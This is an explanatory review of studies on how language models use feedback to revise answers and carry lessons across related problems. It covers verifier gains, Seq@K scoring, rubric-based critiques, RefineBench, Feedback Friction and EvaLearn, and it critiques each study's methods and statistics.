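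Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 36 right and 18 wrong, so 67% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 27 points over the solver alone. If it accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, it lets through 48 of them, and the gain falls to 3 points. A verifier's overall accuracy can hide this problem, because one that accepts every answer from a solver with 90% accuracy is also 90% accurate but gives no gain.

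Models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from checks by a model of a different family. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's mistakes. Strong reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking themselves, perhaps because they already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The strong reasoning models also tended to accept their own wrong answers, whereas GPT-4 tended to reject its own right ones on graph colouring.

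Gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. This counts against Kambhampati's claim that the theoretical difficulty of checking an answer is irrelevant to language models. The evidence better supports his scepticism about self-checking, at least when the model checks a finished answer in a separate pass. In these experiments, however, the verifier only accepted or rejected answers, and the solver never saw the verifier's reasons.

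## Tasks with written criteria: what feedback must say

Competition problems come with an answer key or a set of tests. Nobody can write such a test for a medical reply or a review of a podcast script, so evaluators write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a person or a language model checks the answer against each one. The model that writes the answer usually isn't given the rubric. It may fail to meet a criterion because it lacks the ability or because it wasn't told the criterion, and feedback can help in both cases.

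### From pass@K to Seq@K

Yen and colleagues proposed Seq@K because pass@K can't measure how well a model uses feedback. For a single task, let p_t be the chance that attempt t succeeds after all the earlier ones have failed. The chance of at least one success in K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_K)

With fresh attempts, every p_t is the same and the formula gives pass@K. In Seq@K, the prompt for each new attempt contains the task, the earlier attempts and the feedback on them, so p_t can change between attempts. In the earlier example of five attempts with a 30% chance each, feedback that raised p_t to 60% from the second attempt on would raise the chance of at least one success from 83% to 98%. If the failed attempts in the prompt lowered p_t to 10% instead, the chance of at least one success would fall to 54%. Seq@K is the average chance of at least one success over all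 the tasks in a benchmark.

The score depends on the feedback, so Yen and colleagues compared bare verdicts with raw grader output and critiques. Raw grader output gives the result for each rubric item or, for programs, up to two failed tests with the expected and actual output. A language model, sometimes the same one that wrote the answer, writes the critique with or without the rubric. Some critics gave instructions and others only asked pointed questions.

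The experiments covered 16 models and seven benchmarks, but did not test all 16 models on any one benchmark. AdvancedIF tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. One part of CLBench tests reasoning with specialist knowledge, and another tests applying a system of rules. HealthBench contains medical conversations, ResearchRubrics contains research questions, and MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro ask for a function and then a harder one that builds on it. On most of the rubric tasks, an attempt succeeds only if it meets every required criterion. On HealthBench, it must score at least 75% and meet some safety conditions.

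### A critic that has seen the rubric

The clearest result comes from the specialist-knowledge part of CLBench, where five models tried 30 tasks each, with up to five attempts per task. For each task, Yen and colleagues counted how many of the criteria failed in the first attempt were met in the best later attempt.

| What the model received | Failed criteria later met | Range across the five models |
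|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 36.5% | 31–39% |
| Earlier answers and a verdict | 34.4% | 29–40% |
| Critique by a critic without the rubric | 36.8% | 26–44% |
| Critique by a critic with the rubric | 73.8% | 70–77% |

Critiques from a critic that hadn't seen the rubric therefore helped no more than trying again. The critic's style doesn't explain the difference. For two of the models, the critic with the rubric gave instructions while the one without it asked questions. For the other three, both critics asked questions, and giving the critic the rubric still raised the repair rate by 28 to 42 percentage points.

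One task suggests why the rubric matters so much. The model plays a strength coach for women, and a 20-year-old who plays on a men's netball team asks for a chest training plan. The rubric requires the coach to refuse and to give the user's gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused at once but gave the user's team as the reason. The model can't tell from a verdict of "failed" that its reason was the problem, and a critic without the rubric could easily accept the refusal.

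Models also have trouble recognising improvements they couldn't have made themselves. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash fixed a planted error only when it had feedback. They then showed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the corrected answer and a revision that still contained the error. It preferred the corrected answer in only 54.6% of cases, and otherwise chose the faulty one or called a tie. A critic that misses the same errors as the writer can give it little new information.

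### When a bare verdict is enough

On the programming tasks, a verdict helped some models a great deal. Yen and colleagues ran each model three times. The table shows the share of tasks solved within five attempts, first on MBPP Pro and then on HumanEval Pro.

| Model | Fresh attempts | Verdict only | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7%, 35.8% | 80.7%, 61.7% | 98.5%, 97.5% |
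| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6%, 25.0% | 62.2%, 33.3% | 97.8%, 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3%, 34.2% | 58.5%, 37.5% | 77.0%, 57.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2%, 32.5% | 48.1%, 32.5% | 67.4%, 45.8% |

Sonnet gained 17 points on one benchmark and 26 on the other from being told only that its program had failed. Yen and colleagues think it could work out why. A capable model can trace what a program does, but rereading would not reveal which reason for a refusal the graders had in mind. The two weakest models gained almost nothing, so a pass-or-fail verdict apparently helps only a model that can find its own mistakes.

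The high scores in the last column may partly reflect the model learning what the programs were supposed to do, rather than skill at using feedback. Sonnet solved 36% of HumanEval Pro with five fresh attempts and nearly all of it after seeing failed tests, which suggests that many programs failed because the prompt didn't make clear what the tests required. Yen and colleagues had already removed 15 of the original 100 programming tasks because the tests called a function that the prompt never named, and they warn that other defects may remain.

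### Ignored requests and broken criteria

To find out how revisions fail, Yen and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to label revisions from four of the benchmarks. For each request in the feedback, the model labelled whether the next attempt satisfied it. Of 842 revisions, 22% satisfied none of the requests even partly, 34% satisfied some, and 44% satisfied all. A second model's labels matched for 80% of the revisions it checked, but agreement was weaker on the specialist-knowledge tasks. No people labelled the revisions, and three of the models under study were also Claude models.

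The simplest failure is resubmitting the same answer. On the programming tasks, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to the previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Sonnet or Gemini. In one case, the feedback showed a call to a function that the program didn't define. Qwen's fourth attempt included an explanation that described the mismatch, but its code still used the old name. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured a similar effect in six small models that call software tools. After a failed call and its error message entered the context, the models reproduced the call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before. Most of the effect came from the presence of the call rather than the wording of the message.

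Other revisions change a part of the response that the feedback didn't criticize. In one AdvancedIF task, the model plays a side-hustle adviser that must decline off-topic questions, and the user asks whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 answered the question. After feedback that it should have declined, it kept the answer and changed only the side hustle it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits and then to painting commissions. It failed all five attempts. Gemini 3 Flash, given the same kind of feedback, added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

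Even a revision that satisfies every request can fail, because it may break a criterion that the previous attempt met. GPT-5.2 had this problem when it reviewed a podcast script under 18 requirements. Its five attempts failed the following ones:

```
Attempt 1   4, 8, 11, 16
Attempt 2   8, 11, 16
Attempt 3   4, 16
Attempt 4   4
Attempt 5   11
```

The last revision fixed the violation of requirement 4, on generalisations about groups of people, but broke requirement 11 again by proposing rewrites of passages that the reviewer was supposed to escalate under the rubric. With many criteria, even a small risk that fixing one will break another adds up, as small error rates do over a long solution. This was much less of a problem in programming, where fixing a fault usually left the rest of the program working.

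Seeing its earlier attempts may help a model keep what already works. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts with a summary, the success rate fell by 14.4 points on HealthBench, 7.2 on ResearchRubrics and 6.1 on the specialist-knowledge tasks. It changed by less than 2 points on AdvancedIF and the programming tasks. They didn't test the cause, but a summary can leave out the exact wording that satisfied a criterion. By contrast, the models that Gu and colleagues tested did slightly better without seeing their older solutions.

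### Which model looks best

If models differ in how well they use feedback, a ranking by pass@K can mislead someone who plans to give feedback. On AdvancedIF, Sonnet 4.6 came last of seven models when each had five fresh attempts, solving 50% of 30 tasks. When given the grader's verdict on each rubric item, it solved all 30, tied with three other models. This feedback shrank the gap between the best and worst model from 33.3 percentage points to 6.7. But every model then solved at least 28 tasks, so the benchmark had become too easy to rank them reliably.

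On HumanEval Pro, the gap grew instead, from 10.8 points with fresh attempts to 51.7 points when the models saw failed tests. The growth is clearly real, although its size is uncertain. On MBPP Pro, the gap rose from 18.5 to 31.1 points, which could be due to chance.

Yen and colleagues also compared how much each model gained from its second to fifth attempts when those attempts were fresh and when they followed feedback. Across 26 pairs of a model and a non-programming benchmark, the correlation between the two gains was −0.08. They conclude that Seq@K measures a separate ability. The data support this only weakly, because the 95% interval runs from −0.47 to +0.31 and 11 of the pairs gained nothing from fresh attempts. On AdvancedIF, where nearly every model finished close to 100%, the gain from feedback mostly reflects how low the model started. Sonnet gained 60 points from a start of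 40%, and Qwen3.6 Max gained 33 from a start of 67%.

A more practical experiment simulates a developer choosing among the four programming models. The developer tries each model three times on ten tasks, picks the one with the best score, and then uses it on new tasks, with up to five attempts and failed tests returned as feedback. Yen and colleagues compared picking by pass@5 with picking by Seq@3.

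| | Cost of the trial, pass@5 | Cost of the trial, Seq@3 | Later success, picked by pass@5 | Later success, picked by Seq@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP Pro | $0.41 | $0.38 | 90.2% | 98.4% |
| HumanEval Pro | $1.02 | $0.81 | 70.8% | 96.8% |

Feedback makes prompts longer, but the trial with feedback cost about the same or less because it allowed fewer attempts and more runs succeeded early. On MBPP Pro, using Seq@3 on one task led to about as good a choice as using pass@5 on ten tasks, at about one eleventh of the cost.

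The scores of the four models show why. With fresh attempts on HumanEval Pro, DeepSeek was less than 2 points behind Sonnet, so ten tasks often couldn't separate them. With feedback, it was 40 points behind. It is hardly surprising that a model should be tested the way it will be used, but the test also shows that a short trial with feedback need not be more expensive. With only four candidates, the exact gains don't carry over to other choices.

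The number of revisions a user will accept also matters. On the specialist-knowledge tasks, Gemini 3 Flash made 86% of its total gain on the first retry and ended at 27%. Opus 4.7 trailed it after two attempts, at 17% against 23%, but reached 50% after five. The two had different critics, though, and the same measure changed from 20% to more than 50% for Qwen3.6 Max with another set-up, so this isn't a fixed trait of a model. Yen and colleagues also report that, for the same money, feedback improved success on these tasks more than fresh attempts did, but their cost figures for this comparison leave out the critic.

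### Self-refinement and guided refinement

In an earlier paper, *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, the humanities, mathematics and chemistry. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proof defines its auxiliary variables. GPT-4.1 grades each response, and a problem counts as solved only if it answers yes to every question. Its answers matched human judgements 90% of the time.

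In self-refinement, the model could improve its answer up to four times, or stop, without any feedback on the answer's quality. Scores barely changed, with differences of −2.5 to +2.6 points across all 34 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result and rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first answer and mostly confirmed what it had written. Law was a partial exception, with gains of 7.8 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

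In guided refinement, the model received the checklist items it had failed, reworded as requests. Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, and most large models passed 70%. The small Llama 3.1 8B reached only 30.1%. GPT-5 reached 79.0%, perhaps because a limit of 10,000 tokens cut off some of its answers. When Lee and colleagues gave feedback on only half of the checklist items, models fixed most of the faults the feedback covered and few of the others.

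The study had no comparison group of fresh attempts, so it can't show how much five separate tries would have achieved. That matters less here than in programming, because no plausible number of tries would take Opus 4.1 from 19% to 98% by luck. What the feedback revealed is a more serious question.

### Does the feedback give away the criteria?

In *RefineBench*, a program turned failed checklist items into feedback by changing "Does the response…" to "The response should…", so the feedback was the marking scheme itself, one item at a time. In one ecology problem, the model must identify which three of eight examples of mimicry and warning signals are correct. One checklist item is whether the response lists only the correct ones, "i.e., 1, 4, and 8", so a model that fails this item receives the answer as feedback.

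Yen and colleagues acknowledge the same issue for raw grader output and failed tests, which show the model part of what it will be graded on. Their fresh attempts never had that information. A fairer control would put the rubric in the original prompt for fresh attempts. Neither study ran this control, but Lee and colleagues came close when they showed two models the entire checklist and asked them to improve their answers, without marking which items had failed.

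| Model and information | First answer | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, whole checklist | 4.7% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, failed items | 4.7% | 43.2% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, none | 29.5% | 30.7% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole checklist | 29.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed items | 29.5% | 76.4% | 94.7% |

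After one revision, Llama did as well with the whole checklist as with a list of the items it had failed, and Gemini did nearly as well. Almost all of the first improvement therefore came from learning the criteria. Knowing which items the answer still failed mattered later, when the models with only the checklist stopped improving. Part of that later difference may have arisen because only the models with the whole checklist could decide that they were finished.

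Yen and colleagues reply that their set-up reflects normal use, because people who work with an agent do tell it what was wrong with its last attempt. This is a good answer for tasks where part of the job is learning what the person wants. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it has to be vegan, they have disclosed a criterion that no model could have known beforehand. The reply doesn't work for the ecology problem, which has a right answer that a user asking the question wouldn't know.

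Real users also give less detailed feedback than a rubric provides. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied chat logs in which more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Some users explained how to correct the answer, but others rephrased their request, asked for missing information or wrote only that the answer was wrong. Most of these messages contain much less information than a list of failed criteria, so scores obtained with raw grader output as feedback are closer to an upper limit than to what a typical user would see.

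Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the wording of feedback matters by planting errors in good answers to difficult questions. For example, they reversed a condition, or removed the part of a database command that limited a deletion to inactive accounts, so that the command deleted every account. They then asked a model to improve the faulty answer. A judge given the planted error decided whether the revision had fixed it.

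| What the feedback contained | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each additional piece of information helped, especially for the small model. These errors were in otherwise correct answers, and a good model could find most of them unaided, so the task is more like programming than like guessing a hidden criterion. With feedback taken from real conversations, the share of resolved issues rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. That result is less certain because the judge's decisions agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. The judge also scored a revision by whether it addressed the user's complaint, which a model that never saw the complaint could do only by luck.

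Liu and colleagues had reached a result less favourable to feedback, using a different measure. They had a stronger model answer requests from one set of chat logs again, either from scratch or given the old answer and the user's complaint. An automatic scorer given only the original request rated the feedback-based answer higher in 19% of comparisons. When the scorer's input also included the complaint, the figure rose to 48%. A revision written to satisfy a criterion gets little credit when the scorer's input omits that criterion, so a comparison of feedback with fresh attempts can depend on what the scorer is given.

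### When the feedback is nearly ideal

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models given excellent feedback eventually solve every problem, as they should if missing information were the only obstacle. They used nine sets of problems with definite answers, from competition mathematics and science questions to trivia and multiplication. The solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and each had up to ten rounds per problem. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback with access to the correct answer, the full history and, for some of the sets, a worked solution. A program masked the final answer if the feedback contained it.

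With better feedback, the three Llama models scored 27 to 33 points higher on the 2024 AIME than when they were told only that their answers were wrong, and Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and then scores levelled off below the accuracy a model would reach if it made full use of the feedback. Even the best models stayed 15 to 25 points below that level on the AIME, and the shortfall on GPQA was 3 to 8 points. The Claude models learned to multiply five-digit numbers almost perfectly, but no model got above 20% when the same task used base-16 arithmetic.

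The GPQA result is worse than it looks because each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. Jiang and colleagues found that on multiple-choice questions the models often returned to the same one or two options.

Another model, o4-mini, sorted the problems that the Claude models never solved by cause of failure. Depending on the task and the model, it attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to the solver not using good feedback, and most of the rest to wrong or unclear feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. Some of the 100% figures come from the AIME, where there were only a few failures to sort.

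Some of this feedback was less than ideal because it had to hide the answer. That leaves plenty to say about a faulty derivation but very little about a missing fact. In one example of a model resisting feedback, Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. It chose wheat, citing Norman Borlaug's work on high-yielding varieties. The feedback was to look for the crop that was "actually the catalyst." The model chose wheat again, which was reasonable because the feedback gave no reason to rule it out.

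Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause of the resistance and ruled out several candidates.

- **Confidence.** Models that were surer of their first answer were no less likely to correct it.
- **Familiarity.** How well known a subject was, measured by Wikipedia page views, made no consistent difference.
- **Complexity.** Six-digit multiplication improved more over the rounds than five-digit multiplication did, though it is harder.
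- **Difficult questions.** The three Llama models mostly failed on different problems. Only 7% of the GPQA questions that any of them missed defeated all three.

More random sampling helped little by itself. It worked better when the solver wrote 25 answers each round and a program discarded those the solver had already tried, which suggests that repetition was part of the problem. Repetition can't have been the only cause, because the scores still fell short of the target. The study had no fresh attempts either, and its main experiment ran the Llama models without randomness, which makes repetition more likely.

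Newer models have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, gave GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models a teacher that had the solution but revealed it in only about 0.3% of cases. GPT-5 generally gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even where the two started at the same level, but many hard problems remained unsolved after several rounds. On one equation, the teacher corrected Gemini 2.5 Flash for wrongly assuming that a quantity was small. The model reasoned about the objection but kept its answer, then repeated it without any reasoning after the next, more specific correction.

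Klissarov and colleagues then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on dialogues of this kind in mathematics, rewarding it for reaching the right answer in any round. It nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard mathematics problems when a teacher gave feedback. The skill also carried over to other subjects. With teacher feedback, its average score on abstract puzzles, programming and linguistics problems rose from 31.9% to 38.9%, while training on single attempts left it at 31.9%. Practice at revising helped the model in a way that training on single attempts did not, as it did for the programming models that Gehring and colleagues trained on test results.

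## Series of related problems: feedback carried from one to the next

When a model revises an answer, feedback can identify the exact fault to fix. When it moves on to a different problem, the feedback helps only as far as it applies to both problems. Verma's small programming models showed no measurable gain from two solved examples of other tasks, but those examples included no feedback on the models' own work. In *EvaLearn*, models receive feedback on their own answers to earlier problems of the same kind.

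### Seven problems of the same kind

Each of the benchmark's 182 sequences of seven problems covers one of six task types: summarisation, classification, extracting information from a text, logical reasoning, mathematics, and sequential reasoning, which includes following directions through a maze. Logical reasoning accounts for 360 of the 648 problems, classification for 48, and each of the other four types for 60.

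The researchers started from questions that four annotators all thought people could improve at with practice. Other annotators wrote harder variants, and the researchers kept only questions that three randomly chosen models all got wrong. They put the problems in each sequence in random order, so later problems should be no easier than earlier ones. Every problem has a standard answer and a rubric, and GPT-4o judges whether a response meets all the requirements.

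Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 tried the problems under four conditions.

| Condition | What the prompt contains besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing |
| Few-shot | Three solved problems of the same task type, the same three every time |
| Demonstration | All earlier problems in the sequence, with their standard answers |
| Feedback | The same, plus the rubrics and the judge's comments on the model's own answers |

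The feedback condition therefore supplies much more than feedback. The published prompt has places for the standard answer and the rubric as well as the judge's comments. It has no place for the model's own answer, so the model can learn about its earlier answers only from the comments.

### Measuring progress along a series

A model's accuracy at a position is the share of sequences in which it solves the problem there. *EvaLearn* fits a straight line to the seven accuracies and uses the slope to measure learning speed. If A_m is the accuracy at position m, the slope is the sum of (m − 4) × A_m over the seven positions, divided by 28. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the steepest overall slope, 2.08 percentage points per problem, or about 12 points from the first problem to the seventh.

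A positive slope can come from a single early gain rather than steady learning. The first problem in a sequence has no earlier problems in its prompt, so even the feedback condition begins as zero-shot. If accuracy were 50% on the first problem and 62% on each of the other six, the slope would be about 1.3, even though the whole gain came from one example. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* found that language models learn well from a few examples but not from many, which would fit this pattern.

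For a single task type, the slope is also very uncertain. *EvaLearn* reports that on sequential reasoning, only the thinking mode of Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed meaningful learning, with a slope of 1.89. But each point on its accuracy curve comes from just 17 sequences. At the model's accuracy of 46%, the typical chance error in the slope is about 2.3, larger than the slope itself.

Another measure is the average position of the first correct answer, where a sequence with no correct answer counts as 8. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best result, 1.57. This measure depends mostly on how good the model is to begin with. A model that learned nothing and solved each problem with the same chance p would average (1 − (1 − p)^8) / p, which is 1.54 at o3-mini's accuracy of 64.8%.

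### Five models up, four down

The table gives the share of problems solved in each condition. The last column is the difference between feedback and zero-shot, in percentage points.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Demonstration | Feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 54.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 64.8% | +10.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.4% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 35.6% | +7.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 31.2% | 30.6% | 35.2% | 37.4% | +6.2 |
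| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.8% | 22.5% | 24.1% | 25.5% | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6% | 32.9% | 28.3% | 32.7% | +0.1 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 31.3% | 25.7% | 29.0% | 31.2% | −0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.5% | 40.0% | 36.4% | 41.5% | −2.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro | 57.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% | 51.6% | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.7% | 41.9% | 48.2% | 46.4% | −9.3 |

Five models did better with feedback than zero-shot and four did worse, although two of the nine changes were only 0.1 points.

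Feedback can't be the cause of all these changes. Three fixed examples without feedback raised o3-mini's score by 5.7 points, more than half of its total gain, and lowered DeepSeek-R1's score by 13.8 points, more than it lost with feedback. DeepSeek-R1 did worse whenever its prompt contained other problems.

Comparing feedback with demonstration is fairer because both conditions include the same earlier problems and standard answers. Adding the rubrics and the judge's comments raised the scores of seven models and lowered those of two, for an average gain of 2.2 points. Showing the earlier problems with standard answers had lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points compared with zero-shot. This is some evidence that feedback carries over, but the average benefit is small and part of it may come from the rubrics.

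The overall scores don't support *EvaLearn*'s further conclusion that thinking models benefit more from experience than other models do. Thinking models gained 0.5 points on average, while the other five gained 1.4. The two largest losses and two of the three largest gains came from thinking models.

### Mathematics up, summaries down

| Task type | Models that improved | Models that got worse | Range of changes, in points |
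|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7 | 2 | −7.7 to +18.0 |
| Classification | 6 | 3 | −10.5 to +13.5 |
| Sequential reasoning | 5 | 4 | −17.8 to +16.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 5 | 4 | −12.1 to +14.1 |
| Extraction | 3 | 6 | −8.9 to +5.4 |
| Summarisation | 2 | 7 | −8.1 to +10.9 |

The researchers suggest that mathematics has clear steps, so feedback can locate an error and teach a method. Summarising depends more on what a model learned in training, and extra material in the prompt may hinder it.

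Worked solutions could explain much of the gain in mathematics, where the standard answers average 337 words, long enough to include the working. GPT-4o gained 18.0 points with feedback, but it still gained 13.0 with earlier problems and their standard answers, and 11.1 with the three fixed examples.

The losses in summarisation may have more to do with length. A summarisation problem averages 960 words and its standard answer 221. By the seventh problem, the prompt contains about 7,100 words of earlier problems and answers, not counting the rubrics and comments, compared with about 2,800 in mathematics.

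Many of the changes are also small. With 60 problems in a task type, one problem accounts for 1.7 points in the zero-shot condition, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost that much in summarisation.

### A maze and a copied answer

One of the sequential reasoning problems describes a walk through a maze on a 12-by-12 grid. The walker enters at (3,1), and the task is to find the exit. The correct positions are:

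```
Enter, facing up          (3,1)
4 forward                 (3,5)
Turn right, 2 forward     (5,5)
Turn right, 3 forward     (5,2)
Turn round, 1 forward     (5,3)
Turn right, 3 forward     (8,3)
Turn left, 5 forward      (8,8)
Turn left, 2 forward      (6,8)
1 step back               (7,8)
Turn right, 4 forward     (7,12)
```

In the zero-shot condition, Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed the route correctly as far as (7,8). The walker was then facing left, so a right turn meant facing up. The model took it to mean facing down and ended at (7,4). In the feedback condition, the same maze was the third problem in its sequence. The model first defined the directions, then noted which way the walker faced after every turn, and reached (7,12).

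The second answer uses a better method, but we can't tell from one example where the method came from. The prompt also contained standard answers and rubrics for two earlier problems, and either could have shown the model how to keep track. The improvement could also be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a third of the sequential reasoning problems zero-shot, so even if earlier problems made no difference, up to 2/3 × 1/3 of the 60 problems, or about 13, would be wrong in one run and right in the next. To find the cause, the researchers would have to run the same maze many times with and without the comments.

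In another example from *EvaLearn*, a model copies an old answer, though the paper presents this as evidence of "genuine experiential learning capability". DeepSeek-R1 had to solve this sliding puzzle in at most 12 moves, where M is the gap and each move names the direction the gap goes.

```
Start        Goal
= % j i      % 1 j i
* 1 ? f      = 8 ? f
N M n Z      * F n Z
F 8 0 t      N M 0 t
```

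After struggling with the board, the model referred back to the correct answer to the previous problem, which had several Ups followed by Right and several Downs, and suggested that a similar pattern might work. It answered Up, Up, Up, Right, Down, Down, Down, Right, Up, Up, Up. This is identical to the standard answer the paper prints for a different 4-by-4 puzzle.

The answer is wrong because the gap starts in the third row, so the third Up would take it off the board. In its explanation, DeepSeek-R1 identified the move as invalid and went left instead, but it still gave the original list as its answer. Nine moves solve the puzzle: Down, Left, Up, Up, Up, Right, Down, Down, Down. One case can't explain why DeepSeek-R1's accuracy in logical reasoning fell by 12.1 points with feedback, but copying of this kind would lower accuracy.

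### Separating practice, feedback and length

The zero-shot average counts each of the 648 problems once, but the feedback average is taken over the 1,274 places in the sequences, so it counts most problems about twice. The published figures allow a correction only for the mix of task types. This correction is small, but it changes Doubao-1.5-Pro's result from −0.1 to +0.2, which would bring the totals to six gains and three losses.

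The judge adds some uncertainty too. Human annotators found GPT-4o's verdicts more than 95% accurate for every task type, but an error rate of a few percent matters when four of the nine overall changes are 2 points or less. Such errors mostly cancel out if they are equally common in both conditions, which the annotators didn't check. For the sliding puzzles, the rubric accepts only the exact list of moves in the standard answer, so a different valid solution would count as wrong.

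The biggest difficulty is that a longer prompt, more practice, worked answers and feedback all arrive together. A better design would add them one at a time and keep all the prompts the same length:

| Material before the new problem | What it adds to the row above |
|---|---|
| Unrelated problems | A baseline for prompt length |
| Related problems with the model's own answers | Practice |
| The same, with comments on another run's answers | General advice about this kind of problem |
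| The same, with comments on the model's own answers | Feedback on its own mistakes |

Standard answers and rubrics would need separate conditions.

*Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) used a similar control to test the effect of relatedness in people. After their first success, participants solved 83.7% of later puzzles of the same type but only 44.0% of those of different types. Both groups had practised, so practice in general can't account for the difference.

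A yoked control would give the model comments on another run's answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses this kind of control in a study of learning from rewards. Two copies of a model receive the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depend on its answers. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision-language models* (2025) uses shuffled, reversed and random versions of the history in a picture-matching game, which helps to separate the effect of useful context from the effect of having any context.

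An apparent gain can be much smaller when measured against a control. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) tested a method for reusing computation from an earlier problem, using Qwen3.5-4B on the 2025 AIME. The model scored 26.7 points higher with the method than without it, but only 11.1 points higher than with a random control.

*AdaTutor* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of feedback's content. It tested a simulated student on 300 new school mathematics problems after removing the original problem and conversation from the prompt. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 67.7% after relevant feedback and stayed at 5.0% after irrelevant feedback. The size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary models, because the student followed a written profile of its gaps in knowledge and the feedback worked by changing that profile. A similar comparison of relevant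 and irrelevant feedback on real series of problems would show whether the content matters there.

### Whether newer models gain more reliably

Benchmarks from 2026 show small gains for some newer models, but no reliable improvement across models. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 300 tasks, 50 from each of six benchmarks covering areas such as programming, web research and customer service. The agents had no access to correct answers. After each task, an agent reviewed its own work and any visible results, such as whether a program ran, and saved lessons for later tasks.

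Yan and colleagues combined five ways of saving lessons with three arrangements of the tasks. An agent worked through each benchmark with a separate memory, through all six in turn with a shared memory, or through a mixture of all the tasks. They compared each of the 15 combinations with the same model without a memory.

| Model | Accuracy without memory | Combinations that did better | Average change, in points |
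|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | 4 of 15 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | 14 of 15 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | 13 of 15 | +1.2 |

The results for Gemini and Claude look more consistent than they are, because all 15 comparisons for each model use the same baseline. Yan and colleagues report how much the scores with memory varied across three task orders, but give only one figure for each baseline. If that figure comes from a single run of 300 tasks, chance could easily shift it by 1 or 2 points, enough to turn many small losses into gains.

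They suggest that GPT-5.4 was too weak to benefit, since an agent that fails most early tasks has few successes to learn from. But GPT-5.4's low average comes largely from one set of expert-level academic questions, on which it scored 2% and Gemini scored 52%. On the other five benchmarks, GPT-5.4 averaged 54.5% and Gemini 57.6%, so a general difference in ability seems unlikely to explain why only Gemini benefited.

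How closely the tasks are related may matter more. The average gain was 1.4 points when each benchmark had its own memory and less than 1 point in either shared arrangement. The ACE method, which adds its lessons directly to the prompt, gained 2.3 points with separate memories and lost 1.3 on the mixture. A-Mem, which retrieves only notes that seem relevant to the current task, gained about 2 points in both cases. Selecting what to carry over can evidently prevent some of the harm from unrelated experience.

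*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 648 problems of *EvaLearn*. Three methods gave the model solutions or lessons from the most similar problems it had already tried, instead of using the sequences of seven problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt with high reasoning effort | 39.6% |
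| Material from similar problems | 41.0–42.7% |
| Up to 20 attempts at the same problem, no feedback | 44.9% |
| Up to 20 attempts at the same problem, with self-feedback | 51.7% |

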